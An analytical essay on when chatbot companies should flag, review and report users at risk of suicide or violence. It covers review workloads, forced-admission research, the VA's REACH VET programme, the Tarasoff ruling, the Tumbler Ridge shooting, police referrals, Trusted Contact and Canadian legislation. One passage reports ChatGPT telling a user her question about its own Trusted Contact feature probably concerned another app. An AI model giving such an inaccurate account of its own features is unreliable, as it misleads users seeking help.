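When a person reads a flagged chat, the user loses some privacy. One woman who did this work at OpenAI felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, according to the Pulitzer Center's story on the review team. The other main drawback is the time that review takes, and the team already can't keep up with the millions of messages it has to go through.

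The workload makes this unsurprising. Spending five minutes on each of the estimated 1.2 million ChatGPT users who express suicidal intent in a week would take 100,000 hours, or 2,500 full-time reviewers. Reviewing the 40 million people flagged in the earlier example at the same pace would take more than 80,000 reviewers. By contrast, OpenAI describes using "a small team" in its process for users who plan to harm others.

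A review team that falls slightly behind each day will soon respond too late to help. If 1,100 cases arrive each day and reviewers can read 1,000, then after a month 3,000 cases are waiting and a new one waits three days. An hour's delay may be acceptable for a user who feels hopeless but has no plan, but three days could be fatal for a user who intends to act tonight. Reviewers therefore have to read the most urgent cases first, so they again face the problem of ranking people by risk.

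Each additional false alarm can also make the reviewers worse at their job. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. When equipment sounds all day, nearly always for nothing, staff respond more slowly or stop noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users are in serious danger. With a strict cut-off, the software flags 60 of them and fresh reviewers recognise 95% of those, so 57 get help. A looser cut-off flags 80 but brings ten times as many false alarms, and tired reviewers recognise only 70% of the real cases, so 56 get help. Software with better sensitivity could therefore help fewer people. An operator can check for this by slipping known cases into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

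### Relatives, police and forced admission

A call to a relative can lead to a police visit, and a police visit can lead to forced admission, so the potential harm of each step includes the risk of the next one. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, a relative or neighbour who thinks somebody is dangerous can call a public hotline, and a government delegate decides whether the case justifies a medical evaluation. If it does, police take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor can order a stay of up to five days. Delegates approve 84% of calls, and 78% of the evaluations in the study below ended in forced admission.

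In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) measured the effects of those admissions by comparing the patients of doctors who admit at different rates. Comparing admitted patients with released ones would be misleading because doctors tend to admit the people who seem most dangerous. An emergency doctor who finishes a case takes the next patient on the urgency list, so chance largely determines which doctor a patient sees. A doctor at the 5th percentile of admission rates admitted 64% of patients, while one at the 95th admitted 93%. If these doctors see similar patients, differences in their patients' later outcomes come from the decision to admit.

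The study covered 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65 from June 2014 through 2023. The method measures the effect only on patients whom some doctors would admit and others would release, about 43% of the total. The table gives results for these patients in the three months after evaluation.

| Outcome per 1,000 judgement-call patients | If released | If admitted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Death by suicide or overdose | 11 | 21 |
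| Charged with a violent crime | 33 | 59 |

Forced admission nearly doubled both harms it was supposed to prevent. Lost income may be part of the reason. Patients' earnings fell by $1,128 in the following quarter, about 19% of what employed patients had been earning. More people who had not recently used a homeless shelter also went to one. The researchers did not find good evidence that patients overdosed because they had lost drug tolerance in hospital, or that admission changed how much outpatient care they received.

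The result is closely related to the decision threshold. Only about 11 in 1,000 of these patients would have died within three months if doctors had released them. Perfect protection could save only those 11, and a small increase in risk for the other 989 could cause more deaths than that. The study can't show whether admission also harmed the people who were in real danger. If it did, B is negative, and no improvement in PPV would justify admitting them.

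In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer forcefully criticizes the study and doubts both of its main assumptions: that patients reach doctors at random, and that doctors affect outcomes only through the decision to admit. Random assignment has decent support. Patients' recorded characteristics strongly predicted whether they were admitted but did not predict whether they saw a strict or lenient doctor, though unrecorded differences could remain. The other assumption is weaker, and Emanuel and colleagues accept that nobody can test it directly. A separate team treats patients after admission, which makes this assumption more plausible, but a lenient emergency doctor might also be kinder or better at arranging follow-up care for the people they release.

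The results also may not apply elsewhere. Allegheny County admits an unusually large share of the people it evaluates, so its judgement-call patients may be less ill than those in a county that admits fewer. The study also doesn't cover patients whom every doctor would admit. The paper is preliminary and needs to be replicated in other places. For now, its findings are a strong reason not to assume that forced admission is the safe choice when the danger is unclear, as it will be for most people a monitor flags.

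Emanuel and colleagues also looked at the effect of being brought in for evaluation at all, which is the closest evidence here on police visits. Delegates differ in how readily they approve calls, with approval rates from 73% to 95% among those with the most cases, so the same method works for people referred by family, friends or schools. The researchers found no significant effect on deaths or violent charges, but the estimates were very imprecise and pointed towards harm, so they don't show that the visits were harmless. The researchers also heard many accounts of people who had a bad experience in hospital and then cut ties, or tried to, with whoever had referred them. An operator that contacts a relative could lead the user to cut off one of the few people who might have helped.

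### REACH VET and the use of a low PPV

The best evidence that a low PPV can be useful comes from REACH VET, a suicide prevention programme run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Once a month, software estimates the suicide risk of more than six million patients from 61 facts in their medical records. It flags the top 0.1% at each facility, about 6,300 people in total, or roughly 45 for each of 141 facilities. A coordinator tells each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment, gets in touch with the patient and may offer a safety plan, closer contact or help with coping. Because the programme flags a fixed share of patients, each facility knows how much work to expect.

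In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) tested the REACH VET model on five months of data from 2018.

| In the 30 days after scoring (monthly average) | Suicide | Suicide or attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| All patients with the outcome | 179 | 2,236 |
| Flagged patients with the outcome | 3.4 | 325 |
| PPV | 0.05% | 5.2% |
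| Share of cases missed | 98.1% | 85.5% |

Even a perfect model would have a PPV of only about 2.8% for suicide, because it would flag 6,300 people, fewer than 200 of whom would die by suicide. By the threshold rule, a phone call is worthwhile at a PPV of 5.2% if reaching one person who would otherwise attempt suicide is worth at least 18 needless calls. If the calls work, that standard seems easy to meet.

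In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) compared flagged patients with those just below the cut-off, who were in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. They measured how each group changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after it. People flagged at their worst moment tend to improve anyway, so the researchers ran the same comparison on patients from before the programme began and subtracted that difference. Most of the researchers worked for the VA.

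After adjustment for age and sex, the programme was associated with a drop of five percentage points in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt. Flagged patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits and completed slightly more outpatient appointments, and the share who got a new safety plan was eight points higher. These are useful results for mild outreach that was reaching only about 60% of flagged patients by late 2018.

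The size of the effect on attempts is uncertain, though. The fall was only two points before adjustment, and it is odd that adjusting for age and sex changed the estimate so much when the groups were similar in both. The groups were also changing at slightly different rates before the flags. A randomised trial would have avoided both problems.

As far as anyone can tell, the programme has not reduced deaths. McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on suicide within six months. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), another study by VA staff, followed more patients for up to two years. It also found no effect on suicide, and none on deaths from other external causes or deaths overall. At two years, the estimated suicide risk was 8% lower with the programme, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. The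 study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference in suicides over a year would take about 1.4 million patients.

REACH VET shows that a flag with a low PPV can be useful, but only for attempts and use of care. It also depends on every flagged veteran already having a clinician who can change their treatment, which a chat company can't offer its users. A company could copy the mild response and the fixed workload, but flagging 0.1% of 800 million users would mean contacting 800,000 people.

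### The cost of missed cases

When a monitor misses somebody in danger, that person loses B, the benefit the response would have brought. The loss is small if the response barely works, but large if a direct question or a call from a friend would have prevented a death. The threshold rule already includes this loss, because a larger B lowers the threshold.

A missed case does further damage if somebody treats the absence of a flag as good news. In the VA data, the monthly suicide rate was about 2.85 per 100,000 for all patients and 2.80 for those without a flag. Not being flagged lowered a veteran's estimated risk by less than 2%, too little to justify a clinician being less careful. Lundahl objects for similar reasons to proposals to save money by leaving out patients with low scores. Many patients with severe mental disorders also need treatment whether or not they are suicidal.

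Parents who link their account to a teenager's may also assume that no alert means no problem. That assumption makes the reported failure of those alerts, which Chakarian covers, worse than if parents had never expected any. An operator could reduce this risk by telling parents plainly how many cases the system misses.

A company can also miss cases because it isn't looking for them, and no choice of threshold would fix that. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place after updates made ChatGPT behave more like a friend. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

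Companies and doctors get the blame for a missed case, while the person flagged bears most of the harm from a false alarm. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, Axios reported. A user who stops confiding after an unwanted banner is unlikely to sue. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore call relatives and the police more readily than is best for its users.

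Doctors in Pittsburgh face similar pressure. In 2012, a man whom doctors had previously committed opened fire at a psychiatric hospital there and, according to Emanuel and colleagues, killed two people. At another point, staff had been considering whether to evaluate him again. Hospital administrators told the researchers that doctors often feel pressure from the community to admit people, which may help explain why the county admits so many.

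### Which groups the errors affect

A model's errors can affect some groups more than others even when its overall accuracy looks acceptable. The Markup's *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help* (2024) reported an investigation by The Fuller Project, which found that REACH VET gave priority to white men. The model did not include military sexual trauma, which affects a far larger share of women than men, although VA officials had considered it along with hundreds of other variables. The model was more likely to miss women whose main risk came from sexual violence as a result.

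The VA launched a new version in 2025. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version adds military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Removing race doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, because other facts in a medical record can stand in for it. To check whether accuracy is equal, the VA would have to compare missed cases and false alarms between groups.

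Harris and colleagues made such a comparison for veterans who had recently been in contact with the courts, jails or prisons. These veterans were 0.8% of patients but nearly 12% of those flagged. The model missed 82% of their suicides, compared with 98% for all patients, though the 82% is based on very few deaths. About 1.5% of them were flagged each month, fifteen times the overall rate, and nearly all of those flags were false alarms for suicide. Whether this treats them well or badly depends on the response. If a flag leads to a friendly call from a clinician, they get more help than other patients, but if it led to a police visit, a group with good reason to fear the police would get a disproportionate share of the needless visits.

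Black people made up 28% of the Allegheny County patients evaluated for forced admission but 13.5% of the county's population. Black residents therefore bear a disproportionate share of any harm the system causes, though the gap doesn't prove that more of their evaluations were mistakes, since need or access to other care may differ. A chat company that refers users to this system would expose them to the same inequality, even if its software had the same error rates for every racial group.

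### A trial of responses

How low a PPV is tolerable depends on B and C, which accuracy studies don't measure but a randomised trial could. Researchers would randomly assign consenting users whose scores fall near the cut-off to a banner alone, a banner with a direct question, or a banner with human review. Anyone in obvious immediate danger would get the fullest response outside the trial. The researchers would ask all participants, including those with false alarms, whether they had attempted suicide, whether they had sought help, and whether they still felt able to talk openly.

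Such a trial is feasible if it measures suicide attempts rather than deaths. If 5% of participants would otherwise attempt suicide during the follow-up, detecting a fall to 4% would take about 6,700 people in each group, with the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a 10% fall in suicides, from a yearly risk of 0.1%, would take about 1.5 million people in each group. The largest chat services have enough users for that, but the researchers would also need to link participants to death records.

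Sending the police to people at random would be unethical, but a company could randomly assign borderline cases to its reviewers. Some reviewers would refer more cases than others, and researchers could study the results as Emanuel and colleagues studied doctors. OpenAI makes only about 200 police referrals a quarter, so it would probably need to pool its cases with other companies' for several years to get a clear answer.

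## When to tell another person or the police

Telling a relative or the police reduces a user's privacy even when the monitor has correctly detected danger. An operator could include that loss in C in the threshold rule, but many people think confidentiality shouldn't be traded against other things so easily. Courts and clinicians have argued for fifty years, mostly in cases about therapists, about when an uncertain judgement can justify breaking it.

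### The argument from the Tarasoff ruling

In August 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he meant to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she would have been easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned the student, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her that October.

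The parents of Tatiana Tarasoff, who was killed by a man who had been in therapy, sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they know, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, they might have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps.

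The argument for this duty needs four premises:

1. The therapist has a special relationship with the patient. Without one, the law doesn't usually require anybody to protect a stranger from someone else.
2. Serious harm is foreseeable.
3. The therapist can identify the victim. Later California law made this requirement explicit.
4. A warning has a reasonable chance of preventing the harm.

If all four hold, the victim's safety outweighs the patient's privacy.

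A chatbot company has a much weaker relationship with its users than a therapist has with patients. It hasn't examined them or agreed to treat them, and most came for help with something else. A phone company has no duty to warn people about what its customers say, but it also doesn't listen to their calls. A chatbot company scans conversations for danger, has staff read some of them and decides whether to close the account. Once a reviewer has read a threat and judged it serious, the company looks more like a therapist than a phone company. If a duty to warn began only then, a company could avoid it by reviewing fewer conversations.

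The court knew from the American Psychiatric Association that therapists predict violence badly. It replied that this psychologist had predicted the violence, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. That reply is persuasive when a clinician has met the patient and heard him describe a plan, but much weaker when software flags a user. In the earlier example, a monitor flagged 40 million people to find one mass attacker, and no court has called that many warnings reasonable. The court's reasoning applies to a chat reviewer only in the few cases where the user says something specific and serious.

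Often there is also no identifiable victim. In 1980 the same court found that a county had no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a young man who had threatened to kill an unnamed child there and then killed one. California's current statute makes therapists liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Canada's Supreme Court took a broader view in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case about legal privilege. Its test permits disclosure when there is a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. A school could count as a group under that test, but a general wish to hurt people probably wouldn't identify one.

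The Tarasoff case counts against the last premise, because the psychologist told the police and it didn't help. A chatbot company is in a worse position than he was. It may know only the user's email address and rough location, and it may have no police contact in the user's country. Nobody warned Tarasoff herself in 1969, and a chatbot company can rarely warn the intended victim directly.

The argument therefore supports a duty for chatbot companies only when a trained person has concluded that a user seriously threatens an identifiable person, and the company knows whom to tell. It doesn't support reporting users because of a score, and it doesn't cover users who threaten only themselves. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend therapists' duty to warn to cases of suicide. The parents of a young woman who had died by suicide had argued that her psychiatrist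 should have warned them.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations describing gun violence scenarios and passed it to human reviewers. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided that the account didn't show signs of "credible and imminent planning", which its policy required for a referral. It banned the account but didn't alert the police.

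On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. *Parliament to address AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once the killer's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

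In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy set out a looser rule (O'Leary, 2026). Users no longer have to mention a target, means and timing before OpenAI will treat them as a possible imminent risk. She wrote that under this rule the company would refer the banned account if it found the account today. The letter dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have started it before the shooting, although people often describe the change as a response to the attack.

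The new rule allows the company to report someone even when there is no identifiable victim, whereas therapists in California can be liable only if there is one. The wider rule may be reasonable, because a permission can be broader than a duty. But dropping the requirement of an identifiable victim removes the main limit on how many people the company might report.

### What a structured instrument would have changed

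Under its old rule, OpenAI asked reviewers to look for planning, which is only one of the TRAP-18's eight warning behaviours. Any one of the eight is enough for active management under the TRAP-18, so a reviewer using it might have kept a case open on the account even after deciding that an attack wasn't imminent.

The rule combined the risk of future violence and the risk of imminent violence into one judgement. The HCR-20's summary ratings separate them, so a reviewer could have rated the first "high" and the second "low". OpenAI's ban made it harder to reassess the user later, because the company lost track of someone it had been worried about and didn't connect her to the second account.

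An instrument would also have let the employees see where they disagreed. Two people who rate every item can tell whether they differ about the facts, such as whether the scenarios were fiction, or about how much evidence justifies calling the police. An instrument can help settle only disagreements about the facts.

A structured method might not have led to a referral, and a referral might not have prevented the attack. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so a police visit in June could have prevented it only if the visit's effects had lasted until February. Giansante notes that the authorities are also investigating mental health support and the killer's access to weapons at home.

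This one account is also a poor test of the old threshold, because knowing how the case ended makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. A fair test would count every account that looked equally worrying in June 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 2,000 such accounts in a year and one of the users went on to kill. A rule that referred all 2,000 would have a PPV of 0.05%.

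That is far below the 9.1% that the previous section's example required for a police visit, but a mass shooting is much worse than the harm in that example. If preventing one shooting justified 5,000 needless visits, the threshold would fall to 0.02% and the referrals would be justified. If visits stopped only one attack in twenty, each visit to a real attacker would justify only 250 needless ones, the threshold would rise to 0.4%, and the referrals would not be justified. Reasonable people could defend either answer. OpenAI knows roughly how many similar accounts its reviewers saw but hasn't disclosed the number.

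O'Leary's assurance that the new rule would catch the banned account has the same weakness as testing a model on the data used to build it. OpenAI could run a better test by removing the names from a few hundred old cases, including this one, and having reviewers who don't recognise any of them apply the new rule. The number of other accounts they referred would show the downside of the looser rule.

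### Police referrals in 2026

OpenAI reported in a post on 30 October that it had made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. The post doesn't break the number down by country, type of threat or outcome. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post also leaves out how many accounts the company banned, so readers can't work out what share of bans led to a referral.

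OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news stories as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, which Rijo describes in more detail, is about a Brazilian farmer whom the police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

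He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed and none of ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, it is a serious fault, because a remark can mean something quite different when the chatbot has proposed a story or asked a leading question. Ash's classifier also lacked this context when it received only the user's "yeah". A company that reports someone to the police should send both sides of the relevant exchange.

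Two arrests that OpenAI chose as examples can't show how often referrals are right. It hasn't been established that the man in the Brazilian case would have hurt anyone. The custody order may have protected a child or punished him for what he wrote in despair.

Anthropic has also reported a user. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) relays local reporting that a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude about a plan to attack a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat, and the sheriff said she admitted to using Claude like a "diary".

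This case fits the Tarasoff argument better than Tumbler Ridge does because it has an identifiable target. The charge is more troubling than the referral. Florida's law covers threats that the writer sends or posts in a way that lets another person see them, and the woman apparently didn't know that anyone could see what she wrote. A court may have to decide whether a company's private review counts as another person seeing it. If it does, a private remark would become a crime because of a system that companies present as a safeguard.

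### Why suicidal users are different

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Conversations about hurting somebody else are just as private, so privacy alone can't explain the policy. A better explanation is that a threatened person has a claim to protection that doesn't depend on the user's consent. When a user threatens only themselves, a referral would intrude on the privacy of the same person the company wants to help, and an unwanted police visit may make things worse for them.

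The policy still seems to hold for adults. OpenAI's April 2026 account of its process mentions the police only for an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, it lists crisis resources, encouragement to seek emergency help, alerts to parents, and the trusted contact feature, which had not yet launched. But the account does not repeat the 2025 statement, and the word "currently" in that statement left room for change.

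Teenagers have been a partial exception since September 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote then that the company would try to reach the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. This is easier to defend than the same rule for adults because parents are already legally responsible for a child, but it still depends on the parents being safe people to tell.

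### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations. If software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message or push notification. The alert includes only the information they need to support the teenager. Since July 2026, parents also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Constantin reports that the company is working on a similar alert for accounts it pauses after repeated talk of violence.

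Unlike an alert about a closed account, an alert about distress gives parents an uncertain judgement, and they may respond by demanding to see the phone. A teenager who is gay, or whose distress is about violence at home, may be worse off after a correct alert than after a missed one. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having reviewers check whether the teenager describes the parents as a danger, and by sending those cases to a crisis service instead of alerting the parents.

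The Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, gives adults more control, since they nominate the contact and can remove that person at any time. When ChatGPT warns a user that it may notify the contact, it also suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact first. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and gets a link to advice on how to talk about it.

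The user agreed in advance and chose who would be notified, which answers most of the ethical objections to breaking a confidence. An ex-partner or an abusive parent gets no message unless the user nominated them. OpenAI admits that a notification may not reflect exactly what the user is going through, but a frightened relative may not read the message with that in mind.

Trusted Contact can't help people who don't know about it. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a prompt for it. When a colleague opened a new account, the app offered her a choice of voices but didn't mention the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone typing about suicidal thoughts.

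An emergency is a bad time to ask someone to choose a contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR it would be ideal to offer everyone the option beforehand. In focus groups run by Ursula Whiteside's non-profit, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman was more doubtful, because people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to sign up.

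Low enrolment limits how many people the feature can help. If 5% of users nominate someone, even a perfect monitor can reach only 5% of the people in danger this way, and fewer if people at high risk enrol less often. OpenAI could raise that limit with little effort by asking users to nominate someone during setup, next to the choice of voice.

### The case for telling nobody

The strongest objection to disclosure without consent is that it can deter people from confiding in chatbots, which is what makes detection possible. People tell chatbots what they won't tell anyone else partly because they expect no consequences. Sophie Rottenberg's silence towards everyone else could be a reason for ChatGPT to have told somebody, but if she had expected it to, she might not have told ChatGPT either.

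Justice William Clark argued in his dissent in *Tarasoff* that a duty to warn would discourage dangerous people from seeking treatment and stop patients from being frank, and that more violence would follow. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this idea in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that state laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5%. States that adopted such laws may have differed from others in other ways, so one study of this kind can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives.

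Reporting users to the police can do more harm than good if it deters too many of them from disclosing violent plans. Suppose 1,000 users who would otherwise become violent describe their plans to a chatbot, and a calm conversation stops 100 of them. Reporting users to the police stops 2% of the remaining 900, or 18 more. If the reporting policy made more than about 15% of the original 1,000 keep quiet, conversation and reporting together would stop fewer than the 100 stopped by conversation alone. These numbers are invented, and a more effective police response would raise the 15% threshold. Companies could estimate the deterrent effect by asking users what they would no longer tell a chatbot after reading about a case like the one in Florida.

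Consent is a separate problem. Terms of service may say that staff can review conversations, but few people read them, and a woman who treats a chatbot as a diary hasn't meaningfully agreed to a police report. A therapist normally explains the limits of confidentiality at the start. A chatbot could do the same in one sentence when a conversation turns to violence. Some users would stop there, including some who needed to talk, but the rest would know that what they say could be reported.

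Critics also object to a company making the decision. Police usually need a warrant to read someone's messages, but a company can read them under its own rules, choose its own threshold and pass on the result. American courts generally hold that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches doesn't cover searches a private company chooses to make, and the equivalent right in Canada protects people against intrusion by the state. Users can appeal a wrongful ban by OpenAI, but the company can't take back a police report, and the user may never learn what it sent.

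This objection is a good argument against loose reporting criteria that outsiders can't see, but it doesn't prove that companies should never report anyone. If a reviewer reads that a user is on the way to kill a named person, keeping quiet would be indefensible, and almost everyone who worries about surveillance agrees.

### The precedent of Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, which runs Britain's best-known suicide help line, ran into most of these problems with Samaritans Radar, an app it launched in October 2014. Twitter users could sign up to have it scan the posts of everyone they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" or "help me", and it emailed them when it found one. The people whose posts it scanned hadn't agreed to this, and the app didn't tell them.

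Samaritans argued that the posts were already public. Many people with mental health problems replied that writing for whoever was reading was different from having software pick out their worst moments and send them to somebody. A bully or stalker could also sign up and learn when a target was most vulnerable. Some people said they would stop posting about how they felt. The charity offered an opt-out, but it suspended the app after nine days and closed it permanently the following year.

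Radar failed mainly because subscribers signed up for alerts about other people, who hadn't consented and had no say in who received them. The false alarms might have been tolerable if the people being scanned had wanted the service. Trusted Contact lets the person at risk choose who is alerted. Police referrals and alerts to parents don't offer that choice, although a teenager with a linked account at least knows about the link.

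The comparison is limited because Radar looked only for distress, not for threats to others, and used crude phrase matching that a modern language model would easily improve on. But better software would still have sent alerts to the stalker, and those alerts would have been more accurate.

### Laws on inferred health data

When a monitor flags a user as suicidal, it creates new health information about that person. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally doesn't apply because it covers health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them. Some newer laws do apply, such as Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023), which covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. Under that act, the company needs separate consent to share the information unless sharing is necessary to provide something the consumer asked for.

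Trusted Contact should fit that exception, since the user asked for the alert. Calling a relative about a user's suicidal thoughts without the user's request would be much harder to justify. The act also lets companies disclose data to prevent or report illegal activity, which would probably cover a threat to kill somebody. Suicide isn't a crime, so the law seems to let companies report violence more freely than self-harm, much as OpenAI's policy does.

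European law is stricter in some ways. A company can use health data only with explicit consent or on another listed ground, because the law treats it as a special category. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data revealing sensitive information only by inference can also fall into a special category. One ground covers protecting a person's life, but it applies only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent, and someone who is still typing can usually be asked. National law may provide other grounds, and Britain has one for safeguarding people at risk.

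These laws also matter when choosing an instrument. A company might describe a vague safety score as ordinary content moderation, but it would struggle to describe a stored C-SSRS grade that way. Adopting a clinical scale could therefore bring the company under stricter rules for keeping, sharing and deleting what its monitor finds. Those rules would burden the company, though most users would probably welcome them.

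### New reporting duties in Canada and the United States

Neither country has a general law that requires a chatbot company to tell the police about a dangerous user. Giansante thinks Canada should have one. She compares AI companies with banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and argues that no company should set its own threshold for reporting when it faces no penalty for getting it wrong.

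The comparison with banks also shows the risk of over-reporting. Firms that face a penalty for missing a case, but none for a needless report, will report almost anything. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023. A police force that received even a small fraction of that number about chatbot users would, like a tired review team, struggle to review each one carefully.

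Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, takes a milder approach. Its crisis protocols would be enforced by a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, which DLA Piper (2026) says has substantial powers to investigate and enforce. To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media* lists openness about crisis-reporting thresholds among the duties for chatbots.

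The bill's rules for social media, which the Parliament of Canada has published, show more precisely what such openness might involve. Each operator would have to describe the criteria, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It would also have to tell the regulator how many notifications it made, which agencies it notified and in what circumstances. An operator could comply by saying that it has no criteria. The rule covers only harm to others, and it doesn't require operators to report how many notifications turned out to be justified.

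An Epoch Times article on Bill C-34's AI provisions objects that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will shape how companies treat their users. This worry is fair because a company that fears a fine has a reason to monitor and report users more than the law requires. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

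Much may still change. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, and the responsible minister defended the bill there at the end of the month. British Columbia's attorney general has also asked for a change to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor, told The Canadian Press he thinks existing offences and the bill together would be enough.

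In the United States, the new state laws on chatbots focus on directing suicidal users to help, and California's doesn't require a company to contact the police or a relative. A federal law allows but doesn't require providers of communication services to give the police the contents of messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. It isn't settled whether a chatbot counts as such a service.

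American companies have to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. That duty works better than a duty to report future violence would, because the material is itself evidence of a crime, so the reviewer doesn't have to predict one. Since OpenAI publishes this count, exact counts of police referrals probably wouldn't be hard to publish either.

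### Which safeguards fit which disclosure

No single safeguard works for both a worried relative and a planned attack.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance consent | Telling someone the user fears or distrusts | Few people enrol, and someone planning violence won't |
| Notice to the user | Secret reports and simple misunderstandings | Can alert a person who is about to attack |
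| Independent review | A company being the only judge of its own decisions | Takes time and shows the conversation to more people |
| Published error rates | Thresholds that nobody outside can check | Comes too late for a user already wrongly reported |

When a user seems at risk of suicide, an operator should normally tell anyone else only if the user consented in advance. This respects the user's choice of whom to confide in, and an operator without a nominated contact can still show a help line, ask direct questions and encourage the user to call someone. An exception for an attempt in progress seems reasonable, since the evidence is then much stronger and the person may soon be unable to ask for help.

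Consent is useless as a safeguard when the risk is violence, so the other safeguards matter more. The company can sometimes notify the user before it reports. A reviewer who suspects that a threat is fiction could have the chatbot ask the user, which would clear many novelists without involving the police. When a threat looks real, the company should wait until notice can no longer endanger anyone and then tell the user what it sent. Bill C-34 would instead prohibit social media operators from mentioning a police report when they notify users about what they did with flagged content. Protecting an investigation does not require a permanent ban on telling users.

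According to Giansante, talks between Canada's AI minister and Altman centred on independent review, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. This would take the decision away from a company that worries about lawsuits and headlines. Independent review would be too slow when an attack is expected that night, so urgent cases would have to be reviewed afterwards. Outside experts could also check a random sample of the cases that OpenAI decided not to refer. This is the only one of these safeguards that would catch a mistake like the one many people believe OpenAI made in June 2025.

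Publishing error rates would intrude least on users' privacy. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to any particular figures. OpenAI could ask police forces what they found after each referral. If 60 of 200 referrals turned out to involve a real threat, the true share would probably lie between 24% and 37%, precise enough to compare with a threshold for police visits. Police forces might not always answer, and a visit that found nothing could still have deterred someone. Even so, the public would learn more about the looser rule from three months of honest answers than from any number of successful arrests.
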